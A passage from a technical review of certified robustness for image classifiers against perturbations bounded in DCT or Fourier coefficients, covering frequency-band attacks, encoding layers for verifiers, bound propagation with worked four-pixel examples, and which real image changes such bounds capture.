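# Certified robustness to perturbations bounded in a transform basis, and what the certificates mean in pixel space

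## What does it mean to bound a perturbation in a transform basis?

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which score every label and return the one with the highest score. For more than a decade, researchers have known how to alter an image so slightly that a person hardly notices, yet the network switches to a wrong label. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Researchers in certified robustness try to prove that no alteration in a given set turns a given image into an adversarial example. Most of them describe alterations pixel by pixel. A smaller number use a transform basis, which means they write the image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, usually cosine waves, and limit how much each weight may change.

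### What a certificate asserts

An image x is a list of D numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel in greyscale and three in colour. A perturbation is another list of D numbers, which an attacker adds to x. The usual bound keeps the perturbed image within a pixel ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance of x. The l-infinity norm measures distance by the largest change to any pixel, so an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 lets every pixel change independently by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it allows a large change to one pixel only if the rest barely change. The l-infinity ball is a cube with edges parallel to the pixel axes, and the l2 ball is round.

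A certificate guarantees that a network predicts the same class for every altered version of one input within a specified set, called the perturbation set. It does not cover other inputs or show that the predicted class is correct. Researchers therefore usually report verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate for the whole perturbation set.

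*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, states the problem as a minimisation over the set of perturbed inputs. The quantity minimised is the margin, which is the true label's score minus a rival label's score. If the smallest margin is positive for every rival, no input in the set changes the prediction. A complete verifier solves the minimisation exactly, so when it reports failure, an adversarial example exists. An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the margin, so when it reports failure, the user cannot tell whether an adversarial example exists or the bound is too loose. For ReLU networks, which alternate linear layers with the function max(z, 0), exact verification is NP-complete, and all the complete methods reviewed in the survey take exponential time in the worst case.

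Verifiers can also be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic verifier never certifies an input that has an adversarial example in the set. A probabilistic verifier may certify such an input, but the probability of this, over the method's own random sampling, is below a small threshold such as 0.1%. Randomized smoothing, the main example, classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the majority vote. Its certificate holds for this voting classifier, not for the underlying network.

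Any comparison between certificates depends on whether one perturbation set contains the other. A proof for a set also holds for every subset of it, and a counterexample in a set is also a counterexample for every set that contains it. If two sets overlap but neither contains the other, a proof for one does not cover the part of the other that lies outside it.

### Writing an image in cosines

The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, is the transform behind JPEG compression. It comes in several versions. The common choice is type II with orthonormal scaling, which Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, write out for a row of N pixels. The coefficient at frequency k, for k from 0 to N − 1, is

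c_k = λ_k · Σ_n x_n cos((2n + 1)kπ / 2N), with λ_0 = √(1/N) and λ_k = √(2/N) for k ≥ 1,

and the inverse transform rebuilds each pixel from the coefficients:

x_n = Σ_k λ_k c_k cos((2n + 1)kπ / 2N).

In matrix form, c = Fx and x = F^T c, where each row of F holds one cosine pattern. "Orthonormal" means that every row of F has length 1 and that any two rows are at right angles. It follows that the transpose F^T undoes F, and that an image and its list of coefficients have the same l2 length. For four pixels the matrix is small enough to print:

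```
        0.500    0.500    0.500    0.500
F  =    0.653    0.271   -0.271   -0.653
        0.500   -0.500   -0.500    0.500
        0.271   -0.653    0.653   -0.271
```

The first row measures overall brightness, the second a slope from left to right, and the last two faster alternations. The smooth ramp (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) has coefficients (1.0, −0.446, 0, −0.032). The squared pixel values and the squared coefficients both add up to 1.2, and the first two coefficients account for nearly all of that sum. Natural photographs also have most of their content in a few low frequencies, and JPEG saves space by storing the other frequencies coarsely.

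The two-dimensional transform applies the one-dimensional transform to every row of an image and then to every column of the result, so each coefficient has a horizontal and a vertical frequency. Together, the two steps are equivalent to multiplying by a single D × D orthonormal matrix, and F stands for that matrix when x is a whole image. Researchers commonly transform each colour channel separately. Some also divide the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks first, as JPEG does, which gives 64 frequencies per block.

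The discrete Fourier transform, or DFT, also splits an image into frequencies, but it uses complex exponentials instead of cosines. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the coefficient at frequency (u, v) of an M by N pixel image as the sum of x(m, n) · exp(−j2π(um/M + vn/N)) over all pixels, where j is the imaginary unit. Each coefficient has an amplitude and a phase, and the phase determines where the wave's crests fall.

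This makes "a bound of e" ambiguous in ways that the DCT avoids. One can limit the amplitude of a coefficient's change, which gives a disc in the complex plane, or limit the real and imaginary parts separately, which gives a square. For a real image, the coefficients also come in conjugate pairs, so they cannot all change independently. The scaling differs too. The formula above puts the whole factor 1/(MN) into the inverse, so for a 32-by-32 image its coefficients are 32 times larger than orthonormal ones, and the same e is a 32 times tighter limit. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, phrase their analysis in terms of the DFT but compute with the DCT, simply to avoid complex numbers.

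### A tilted box, and a flat one

A change to an image is itself a list of D pixel values, so it has DCT coefficients of its own. Let c now stand for those. Choose a mask, that is, pick the d coefficients that may change. Allow each of them to move by at most e in either direction, and hold the others at zero. The perturbation set is then

x + F^T c, with |c_k| ≤ e for every k in the mask and c_k = 0 for every other k.

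Since F is linear, the coefficients of the altered image are those of x with c added. So the set consists of all images whose coefficients match those of x outside the mask and differ from them by at most e inside it.

Bounding each pixel by e would give a cube of side 2e with its edges along the pixel axes. Bounding all D coefficients by e instead gives the same cube, rotated so that its edges point along the cosine patterns, because multiplying by F^T preserves lengths and angles. If one coefficient must be zero, the cube has no thickness in that direction. If only d < D coefficients can vary, the set is therefore d-dimensional and has zero volume in the D-dimensional pixel space.

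Take four pixels and a mask that keeps the first two coefficients. The set is a flat square of side 2e, centred on x. Moving parallel to one pair of edges brightens or darkens all four pixels equally. Moving parallel to the other pair tilts the brightness, raising the left of the image while lowering the right, or the reverse. At the corner where both coefficients equal e, the pixels change by

(1.153e, 0.771e, 0.229e, −0.153e).

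The opposite corner has all the signs reversed, and the other two corners are left-to-right mirror images of these. The first pixel has already moved by more than e. But changing the first pixel alone, by any nonzero amount t, gives a perturbation outside the square, because its coefficients are (0.5t, 0.653t, 0.5t, 0.271t) and the mask requires the last two to be zero.

A bound of e on coefficients and a bound of e on pixels thus describe different sets, and neither contains the other. The corner just described lies outside the l-infinity ball of radius e. Conversely, raising every pixel by e stays within that ball, but the first coefficient of this change is 2e, so it lies outside the coefficient box even when no mask applies. By the rule about sets, a certificate for one does not carry over to the other. (Pixel balls of other radii do enclose the box, or fit inside it when it is not flat.)

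The gap shows up in practice. Awasthi, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces*, define an l-infinity bound on DCT coefficients in this way, with no mask. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, by adversarial training, which feeds a network adversarial examples as it learns. One network was trained against attacks on pixels and the other against attacks on DCT coefficients. The pixel-trained network classified 44.0% of test images correctly under a pixel attack and 27.3% under a DCT attack. The DCT-trained network classified 11.8% correctly under the pixel attack and 51.9% under the DCT attack. A stronger attack could lower any of these figures, but weak attacks alone would not easily explain why each network did better against the kind of attack it was trained on.

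### Why anyone bounds coefficients

Researchers bound perturbations in a transform basis partly because they find pixel balls a poor proxy for what people can see. Awasthi and colleagues show CIFAR-10 images that look unchanged after their DCT attack, even though their pixel l-infinity distance from the originals is much larger than 0.03, the distance researchers generally accept as invisible on that dataset. A pixel ball of radius 0.03 excludes these images, and a ball large enough to include them would also include much coarse pixel noise that nobody needs to defend against.

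A transform basis may also describe a smooth change to every pixel with only a few coefficients, so a verifier that takes the coefficients as inputs has d variables to handle instead of D.

The third motive is that attackers already work with frequencies. In *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio (2025) start from the claim that existing verifiers handled changes to pixels or to a generative model's internal codes, while research on attacks kept exposing weaknesses in the frequency domain.

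### Attacks by frequency band

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) made low frequencies a concern with *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*. They started from the attack that had won a 2017 competition at the NeurIPS conference, which raises the network's error in small gradient steps. They added a mask that transforms the perturbation with the DCT, sets the forbidden coefficients to zero, and transforms it back. They used photographs 299 pixels on a side from ImageNet, a large dataset with a thousand classes. A typical low-frequency mask kept 128 by 128 coefficients, about 18% of the total. Other masks kept the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies. The low-frequency mask beat them every time, so its advantage did not come merely from searching a smaller space.

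They attacked the strongest adversarially trained network then available and the top four defences from the competition, each of which put a preprocessing step in front of an ensemble containing that network. With pixel changes limited to 16/255, low-frequency perturbations fooled the defended models about as often as an undefended one. The winning defence, a trained denoiser, added no protection against them. When only undefended models were involved, the mask gave the attacker no advantage.

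Any perturbation within the 16/255 limit belongs to the pixel ball, whatever its frequencies, so the low-frequency examples were also counterexamples to pixel robustness. The standard attack had often failed to find them, especially when it had to transfer from one network to another, and the defences' scores therefore overstated their robustness. A certificate over the pixel ball covers every perturbation in it, including those an attack would miss, so this finding supports the use of proofs more than it supports any particular basis.

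Sharma and colleagues also report two limits to the effect. At 16/255, the low-frequency perturbations were visible, though they did not change what a person would say the picture shows. On CIFAR-10, the effect disappeared. Restricting the attack from all 32 by 32 frequencies to the lowest 4 by 4 reduced its success rate against an adversarially trained network from 54.6% to 26.5%. They attributed this to such small images lacking a rich spectrum to exploit.

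Maiya and colleagues disagreed about the cause. They measured how strongly a network's output responds to a perturbation at each frequency, averaged over whole validation sets. Ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 responded most to high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted the response towards low ones. On ImageNet and its reduced version, Tiny ImageNet, networks already responded mainly to low and middle frequencies before adversarial training. This remained true when the researchers shrank the ImageNet pictures, which is evidence against image size as the explanation.

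In another experiment, they deleted frequencies during training. Dropping 90% of the lowest quarter of the spectrum reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. They concluded that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon, and that their frequencies depend on the dataset. Wang and colleagues had inferred from CIFAR-10 that adversarial training shifts a network's attention from high to low frequencies, but that inference fails on the larger datasets.

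In the l-infinity version of these attacks, each step keeps only the sign of the masked gradient, and Maiya and colleagues note that this leaks some energy into frequencies the mask excludes. The perturbations they tested were therefore bounded in pixel space but only roughly confined in frequency. The flat box defined above has a hard limit on every coefficient, so attack success rates for one set do not transfer directly to the other.

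Work since 2025 shows that the frequencies at which a network is vulnerable also depend on its architecture. Chen and colleagues spliced images together, taking frequencies below a cutoff from an adversarial example and those above it from the clean original. They found that an ordinary convolutional network was vulnerable to changes in the middle and high frequencies, and an adversarially trained one to changes in the low and middle frequencies. By filtering adversarial images, they also found that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are vulnerable in the low and middle range even without adversarial training. Maiya and colleagues could hardly have seen this effect of architecture, since both of the designs they tested were convolutional.

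The dataset effect has broadly held up. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet relies less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added random noise to one block-DCT frequency at a time in 1,000 ImageNet images. The noise did less harm at higher frequencies, with some oscillation, in a convolutional network, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained network. Random noise is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack, but the agreement across three such different models is still some evidence.

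In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) question the habit of choosing frequency bands by hand. They replace the orthonormal basis with a Gabor frame, a set of localised waves that outnumber the image's pixels. Their perturbation set is an ellipsoid. They crafted attacks on one model and tried them on others, using defended ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust networks. Their method succeeded 63.4% of the time on average, compared with 32.1% for an existing Fourier attack and 30.9% for AutoAttack, the standard battery of pixel attacks.

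The new method's large advantage needs careful interpretation because Kouni and colleagues matched the sets by volume. An ellipsoid and a cube of equal volume each contain points outside the other, so some of the successful perturbations may lie outside the pixel ball that the defended models were trained for. Perturbations outside the ball are real failures, but they do not refute a claim of robustness within it.

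Low-frequency attacks also have no clear advantage against at least one large multimodal model. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, using 400 multiple-choice items and pixel changes of up to 8/255. Attacks without a frequency limit succeeded on 81% of items, attacks confined to low frequencies on 79%, and attacks confined to high frequencies on 82%. Random noise in any band flipped roughly half of the model's answers, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, a certificate with a low-frequency mask would have covered none of the purely high-frequency attacks. The literature offers no default mask, so whoever chooses one has to justify it for their dataset and architecture.

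## How does a verifier certify a network against bounded coefficients?

Most verifiers accept a box as their input set, with a lower and an upper limit for each number the network receives. The coefficient box is tilted in pixel space, so limits on individual pixels cannot describe it. Hanspal and colleagues leave the verifier unchanged and put the inverse transform in front of the network as an extra layer. The combined network takes coefficients as its input, so the limits on the coefficients form a box that the verifier can accept.

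### The encoding layer

Write f for the classifier and c for the d coefficient changes that the mask permits. The encoding layer computes

E(c) = x + F_M^T c,

where F_M consists of the d rows of F that belong to the mask. In neural-network terms this is an ordinary linear layer. Its weights are the permitted cosine patterns, and its bias is the image x. Because the image sits in the bias, the layer's input holds only the perturbation, and an input of zeros returns the original image.

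To certify f at x, a user takes these steps:

1. Choose the mask and the bound e, and build E.
2. Join E to f, which gives a network that maps d coefficient changes to class scores.
3. Compute the margin over each rival label from these scores.
4. Give the verifier the interval from −e to e for each of the d inputs, and ask it to prove that every margin is positive.

The change of coordinates is a one-to-one correspondence between the box of coefficients c and the set of perturbed images, so certifying the network over the box is equivalent to certifying it over that set. If the verifier finds a c that makes a margin negative, E(c) is an adversarial example, which the user can confirm by running f on it.

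The idea of a prepended layer predates its use with frequencies. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) introduced a version called Semantify-NN in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*. Their layer turns a few parameters, such as a hue shift or a rotation angle, into an altered image. They build it from functions that verifiers can already bound, so any verifier for norm balls can work on the parameters. This gave certificates two to three orders of magnitude larger than converting the same colour change or rotation into a pixel ball and running the same verifiers on that.

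Semantify-NN may not have been the first to prepend a layer to the network. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) uses a prepended layer for blurring and sharpening, and also credits a 2018 paper by Kouvaros and Lomuscio. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM-Based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) is closer to the frequency work. It adds an encoding head to a network to verify sets in the latent space of a generative model. The cosine case is easier than most of these because the inverse DCT is a fixed matrix. Hue and rotation need non-linear layers, which a verifier usually has to approximate.

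### Modules for the Fourier transform

For the DCT, the layer needs only two matrix products. If G is the DCT matrix for a single row of pixels and C is the square array of coefficient changes, the pixel changes are G^T C G. Hanspal and colleagues worked mainly with the DFT, which requires a more complicated layer because most verifiers cannot propagate bounds through complex-valued layers.

They therefore store the coefficients as two real arrays, R for the real parts and I for the imaginary parts, stacked one above the other. Let the inverse DFT matrix be A + jB, with A and B real. Multiplying the coefficients by it gives new real and imaginary parts, P and Q:

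```
[ P ]     [ A   -B ] [ R ]
[ Q ]  =  [ B    A ] [ I ]
```

The first product transforms the array in one direction. The second, PA − QB, transforms it in the other direction and keeps only the real part, which is the change to the pixels. Both steps are real linear layers with constant weights.

In the DFT of a real image, the coefficients at opposite frequencies have equal real parts and opposite imaginary parts, so half of them determine the rest. An optional module uses this conjugate symmetry to take only half the coefficients as input and fill in the others by flipping the array and negating the imaginary parts. Hanspal and colleagues left this module out of their verification experiments because their masks already kept the number of inputs small.

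Leaving out the module does not change the set of images. If opposite frequencies vary independently within the same limits, taking the real part at the end averages each pair into a symmetric one that still obeys those limits. However, leaving out the module increases the number of inputs. A three-by-three block of frequencies around zero has nine complex coefficients and hence 18 real inputs, although nine would describe every real image in the set.

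For colour images, another module, a 1 × 1 convolution with a weight of one and no bias, copies one greyscale perturbation to all the colour channels. The perturbation set then describes changes in white light, which brighten or darken red, green and blue together, and the verifier has a third as many inputs. A user who wants to cover shifts in colour tone has to leave out this module.

The last module keeps pixels within the valid range. After the layer has added the perturbation to x, some values may lie below 0 or above 1, and the module clips them with

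clip(v) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(v)).

For v below 0, the inner ReLU gives 0 and the result is 0. For v between 0 and 1, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged and the result is v. For v above 1, the outer ReLU gives 0 and the result is 1. Nesting two ReLUs is an indirect way to write a clip, but nearly every verifier handles ReLUs well.

Clipping also changes which images the certificate covers. Without it, the verifier must consider images with pixels outside the valid range, and may report one of them as a counterexample. Clipping makes every image valid but can push coefficients outside the box, because cutting off the top of a smooth wave introduces new frequencies. Both sets contain every valid image in the coefficient box, so either certificate covers those images. The clipped version also covers the images that a camera or image file would produce by saturating.

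Hanspal and colleagues add two modules for special cases. One interpolates linearly between the Fourier amplitudes of two pictures, such as a daytime and a night-time picture, while keeping the phases of the first. Its only input is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the position between the two sets of amplitudes. Its weights depend on both pictures, so the user must rebuild it for each new input picture, which is acceptable for verification but was too slow for training. The other module refines the frequency grid so that the layer can produce waves longer than the image is wide, which suit very gradual changes in brightness.

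Plots of a Fourier spectrum usually put frequency zero in the centre, but the encoding layer's input must have it in the corner of the array, so Hanspal and colleagues rearrange the limits before passing them to the layer. A user who draws a low-frequency mask on a centred plot and forgets to rearrange it would certify the network against high-frequency perturbations instead.

### Limits on amplitude and phase

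With the DFT, a user may prefer to limit the amplitude and phase of each coefficient, but the encoding layer needs limits on the real and imaginary parts. Hanspal and colleagues convert the amplitude and phase limits by finding the smallest axis-aligned rectangle in the complex plane that contains all the allowed values.

An amplitude range and a phase range together define a piece of a ring. Its extreme real and imaginary parts lie either at one of its four corners or where the outer arc crosses an axis. For example, the lowest real part is minus the largest amplitude if the phase range includes 180 degrees, and otherwise the smallest real part among the four corners. The other three limits follow the same pattern.

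The conversion is sound because the rectangle contains every allowed value, but loose because it also contains values the user meant to exclude. Suppose the amplitude is exactly 1 and the phase lies between 0 and 90 degrees. The allowed values form a quarter-circle arc, but the rectangle is the whole unit square, which includes 0, where the wave is absent, and 1 + j, where its amplitude is 1.41.

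The excess also compounds across coefficients. When only the amplitude is bounded, the enclosing square has 1.27 times the area of the disc of allowed values, and for nine independent coefficients the volume ratio is about 8.8. A counterexample from the verifier may therefore lie outside the allowed set, so the user has to check its amplitudes and phases before accepting it. This problem does not arise with the DCT.

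### Following the limits through the network

Bound propagation turns limits on the inputs into guaranteed limits on the margins. IBP does this by keeping a separate lower and upper limit for every value in the network. Linear bound propagation keeps more information. As Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, it looks for a vector a and a number b such that

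margin ≥ a · v + b for every input v in the box.

The right-hand side is smallest when each input with a positive entry in a is at its lower limit and each input with a negative entry is at its upper limit. If this minimum is above zero, the margin is positive throughout the box.

The verifier builds a and b backwards, starting from the margin and substituting one layer at a time. A linear layer needs no approximation, since a linear function of a linear function is linear. A ReLU needs none either if its input stays on one side of zero. If the input can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the verifier replaces the ReLU with two straight lines. The upper line rises from 0 at input l to u at input u, and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. With l = −1, the upper line is 0.5 too high at zero when u = 1, but only 0.17 too high when u = 0.2.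 So in a ReLU network, all the approximation error comes from ReLUs whose input range straddles zero, and narrower ranges give smaller errors.

When the substitution arrives at the encoding layer, the verifier has a bound of the form a · x′ + b, where x′ is the perturbed image. Leave clipping aside and replace x′ by x + F_M^T c. The bound becomes a · x + b + (F_M a) · c, and its smallest value over the coefficient box is

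a · x + b − e · Σ |(Fa)_k|, summed over every k in the mask.

The vector a gives how strongly the bound depends on each pixel, and Fa is its DCT. The largest possible drop in the bound is therefore e times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients of Fa that the perturbation is allowed to change. If the bound depends mainly on rapid alternations between neighbouring pixels, a low-frequency perturbation can lower it only slightly.

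### A four-pixel example

Take the four-pixel ramp (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) again, with a mask that keeps the first two coefficients. Let the classifier be a single linear layer with the margin

x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − x_4 + 0.5,

which equals 0.1 for the ramp. The score weights are (1, −1, 1, −1), and their DCT is (0, 0.765, 0, 1.848). The first coefficient's effect cancels, and the second changes the margin by 0.765 for each unit. The large fourth entry does not matter, because the mask excludes it. The exact worst drop is 0.765e, and the prediction is safe for any e up to 0.13.

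Now suppose that the verifier reduces the encoding layer's output to separate pixel intervals, as IBP does. Over the whole perturbation set, the largest changes to the four pixels are

(1.153e, 0.771e, 0.771e, 1.153e).

IBP then takes the worst case for each pixel separately. It lowers the first and third, raises the second and fourth, and adds up the four effects to get a drop of 3.85e. This is five times the true drop, so the verifier can certify the ramp only for e below 0.026.

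The perturbation behind the figure of 3.85e does not belong to the set. Its fourth coefficient is −1.631e, which the mask requires to be zero, and its second is −1.09e, which exceeds the bound. Each of the four pixel limits is correct taken alone. The error comes from forgetting that only two numbers determine all four pixels, so that the pixels cannot move independently. (A verifier that used one common radius for every pixel, as an enclosing pixel ball does, would do still worse, at 4.61e.)

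IBP can avoid this particular loss if the user first merges the encoding layer with the network's own first linear layer. If that layer has weights W and bias b_1, the two together compute

W(x + F_M^T c) + b_1 = (W F_M^T) c + (W x + b_1),

which is one linear layer from coefficients to the first hidden values. In the example, the merged weights for the two coefficients are 0 and 0.765, so IBP returns a drop of 0.765e, the exact answer. In general, merging gives the exact range of each value in the first layer, because the positive and negative contributions cancel before IBP takes absolute values. The product W F_M^T is the same for every image, so the user computes it once per mask and then updates only the bias.

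Merging prevents this loss at only one step, and IBP can lose the same kind of information at the next. Let a hidden layer compute p = ReLU(x_2 − x_1) and q = ReLU(x_4 − x_3), and let the margin depend on p − q. For the ramp, both differences start at 0.2. When the second coefficient changes by t, both become 0.2 − 0.383t, so p − q stays at zero. Even after merging, IBP bounds p and q separately, each within 0.383e of its starting value, so it allows p − q to change by up to 0.765e in either direction. Linear bound propagation correctly gives zero change for every e below 0.52, because the inputs to both ReLUs stay positive in that range.

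In linear bound propagation, the final substitution passes through the encoding layer exactly, so merging makes no difference to it. But the verifier also needs an input range for every ReLU before it can draw the two lines, and it must trace these ranges back to the coefficients too. If it computes them from pixel intervals, the ranges are too wide and the lines too loose, even though the final substitution is exact.

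Clipping prevents merging because it puts ReLUs between the two linear layers. The user can safely drop the clip if no pixel can leave the range from 0 to 1. This is true of the ramp at e = 0.13, where every pixel stays between 0.04 and 0.96, but not of most photographs with fully black or white areas.

### How much the dependence matters in trained networks

Brückner and Lomuscio certify networks against image blurring by prepending a linear layer whose single input sets the strength of the blur. They compare this with an earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, which gives each pixel its own interval, from the darkest to the brightest value in its neighbourhood. The interval method, with three-by-three neighbourhoods, certified none of the test cases on any of four benchmarks. With the prepended layer, the verifier certified 44 of 45 cases against a full-strength box blur on small networks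 for handwritten digits, and 32 of 50 on a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters.

This contrast overstates the value of keeping pixels dependent, because part of the gap arises from the interval method's much harder task. That method has to prove robustness to every blur-like filter of the given size whose weights lie between 0 and 1, while the prepended layer covers one filter at varying strength.

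*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) reports a similar result for VeriS, a tool that prepends filters to networks for images, speech commands and heart recordings. VeriS certified 2,582 of 3,564 problems, while a version with separate input intervals certified none. Nearly all of the interval runs ended in a counterexample, but these lay in the region the intervals had added, and no filter in the original set could produce them. The paper notes that its intervals may not be the tightest possible. The four-pixel example is tiny, but it holds the perturbation set fixed.

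VeriS also shows that different ways of writing the same prepended function can lead to different verification results. For time-warping, which stretches and compresses a signal, the tool needs a non-linear layer with absolute values. With a naive encoding of this layer, verifiers solved none of 1,944 problems. After the developers merged adjacent linear operations and rewrote each absolute value as ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), verifiers solved 947. The developers made both changes together, so the result does not show how much merging alone helped.

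### Splitting coefficients or neurons

If the first bound is too loose to settle the question, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into subproblems and bounds each separately. The verifier proves the original claim if it proves it for every subproblem, and refutes the claim if it finds a counterexample in any of them.

Splitting on inputs means cutting the coefficient box in two, for example into negative and positive changes of one coefficient. In each half, the range of every hidden value shrinks or stays the same. Some ReLUs then have input ranges that no longer straddle zero, so the verifier can represent them exactly, and the linear bounds on the others get tighter. One cut can therefore tighten the bounds on thousands of neurons.

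The number of boxes limits this approach. Halving the range of each of nine coefficients once gives 512 boxes, and halving each twice gives 262,144. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor, so either number is manageable for small networks. With 49 coefficients, halving each range once gives about 560 trillion boxes. Verifiers need fewer boxes than these worst cases because they split one coefficient at a time and discard each box once they have settled it, but the number still grows exponentially with d.

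Redundant inputs make this worse. The nine Fourier coefficients in a three-by-three block need nine real inputs with the symmetry module and 18 without it. Halving every input's range once therefore produces 512 boxes with the module and 262,144 without it. Hanspal and colleagues computed the certificates for their additive perturbations with auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library on which alpha-beta-CROWN builds. Bound propagation alone does not split inputs, so the extra inputs added little computation. Anyone adding input splitting to their method would benefit from using the symmetry module.

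With many free coefficients, verifiers usually split on neurons instead. They pick an undecided ReLU, meaning one whose input range straddles zero, and consider the negative and positive inputs separately. The ReLU outputs zero in the first case and its input in the second, so it is linear in both and its approximation error disappears. The number of cases depends on the number of undecided ReLUs, not on d. The convolutional network that Hanspal and colleagues tested has about 62,000 ReLUs, which is too many to split on all of them, but a verifier may need to split on only a small fraction.

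Brückner and Lomuscio recommend input splitting for low-dimensional perturbations and neuron splitting for high-dimensional ones. The VeriS experiments support the recommendation for low-dimensional perturbations. With a single input, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 95% of the low-pass filter problems when it split on the input and 39% when it split on neurons. For motion blur in images, input splitting solved 77 to 81% and neuron splitting 65 to 70%. For time-warping, where the prepended part adds millions of neurons, the gap was only two to six percentage points.

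All of those problems have d = 1, so they don't show at what value of d one strategy overtakes the other. For a mask of 9 or 25 coefficients, it is sensible to try both. NeuralSAT, another verifier, chooses between the two strategies automatically, and it was the most successful tool in the VeriS tests on blur and on time-warping.

### What current verifiers accept

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN requires its input set to be a hyper-rectangle, a box with edges along the input axes, but it accepts a much wider range of functions. Li, Zhong and colleagues describe the function it takes as a computation graph, a network of elementary operations such as additions, matrix products and ReLUs. The coefficient limits form the hyper-rectangle and the encoding layer becomes one more operation in the graph, so the user needs no new code inside the verifier.

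The MATLAB verification toolbox NNV3 (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) defines its input sets as star sets. A star set consists of an anchor point, a list of generator directions and linear inequalities on the amount of each generator. It describes a coefficient box when the anchor is x, the generators are the d permitted cosine patterns, and the inequalities keep each amount between −e and e. This star set is the tilted, flat box in pixel space, so the user needs no encoding layer.

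Star sets can also express constraints that a box cannot, such as a limit on the combined change of two coefficients. With alpha-beta-CROWN, the user would have to enclose such a set in a larger box, which makes the analysis somewhat looser. The star set stays exact through every linear layer because NNV3 just transforms the anchor and the generators. At ReLUs, NNV3 can either split the set, which keeps it exact but may produce very many pieces, or enclose the result in a single larger star.

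A box input can include pixel changes as well as coefficients. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, by Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, combines a blur with independent noise on each pixel. It feeds both into one linear layer and passes the result to alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT or Venus. The same construction works for cosines if the layer computes x + F_M^T c + r, where r holds the pixel changes, each at most ρ in size. In the four-pixel example, the worst drop becomes 0.765e + 4ρ. The set is no longer flat, because r gives it some thickness in every pixel direction. But the verifier now has d + D inputs instead of d, which makes splitting on inputs impractical for an image of ordinary size.

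## Which real changes to an image can coefficient bounds describe?

A certificate over a coefficient box matters in practice only if the box contains changes that happen to real images. Whether it does depends on how each change affects the coefficients. Here X_k is the image's coefficient at frequency k, and A_k is the amplitude of that coefficient.

| Change | Coefficient afterwards | Limits on the change depend on |
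|---|---|---|
| Additive, such as stray light | X_k + c_k | neither the image nor anything else in the scene |
| Filter, such as blur | H_k · X_k | the image |
| Amplitude mixing, such as day to night | X_k with its amplitude moved towards that of a second image | both images |

Hanspal and colleagues designed their framework for perturbations such as slow changes in intensity, white noise, kernels and changes of domain. But only additive changes have limits that a user can fix once and reuse for every image.

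### Light that adds and light that multiplies

Haze and glare add light to a scene, usually smoothly. In a 32-by-32 greyscale image, raising every pixel by t changes the first DCT coefficient by 32t and leaves the others unchanged. For an even slope in brightness from left to right, the lowest horizontal frequency accounts for 98.6% of the squared length, and odd multiples of that frequency account for the rest.

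Because of the remaining 1.4%, the certificate does not cover an exactly uniform slope. A mask that keeps only the lowest frequencies sets the higher odd ones to zero, so the slope lies just outside the flat box. The user can add the missing frequencies with small limits (the next one needs about a ninth of the first) or add the slope itself to the encoding layer as an extra pattern. A shadow with a sharp edge lies much further outside the box, because an edge needs many frequencies.

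Dimming a lamp scales its light, so bright pixels lose more than dark ones. The four-pixel ramp (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) had coefficients (1.0, −0.446, 0, −0.032). Dimming it by 10% changes them by (−0.1, 0.045, 0, 0.003). The fourth change is tiny, but a mask that allows changes only to the first two coefficients rules it out, whatever the value of e. A user who expects lamps to dim should therefore multiply the image by a smooth field instead of adding one. The image is fixed during verification, so the result is still linear in the field's coefficients, and one linear layer can compute it.

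### What a filter does to coefficients

A filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, using the same weights everywhere. This operation is called convolution, and the grid of weights is the kernel. Box blur weights all the pixels in a square equally, and motion blur does the same for the pixels along a line.

A convolution filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of nearby pixels. If the image is a single complex wave, the filter adds weighted, shifted copies of that wave. Shifting a complex wave only multiplies it by a constant, so the result is the original wave times one constant, the gain H_k. Any image is a sum of such waves, so the filter multiplies each Fourier coefficient by the gain at its frequency. This result, the convolution theorem, holds exactly if the image wraps around at its edges. The filter also multiplies each DCT coefficient by a gain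 if the kernel is symmetric in both directions and the image is mirrored beyond each edge.

For a row of N pixels, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours has the DCT gain

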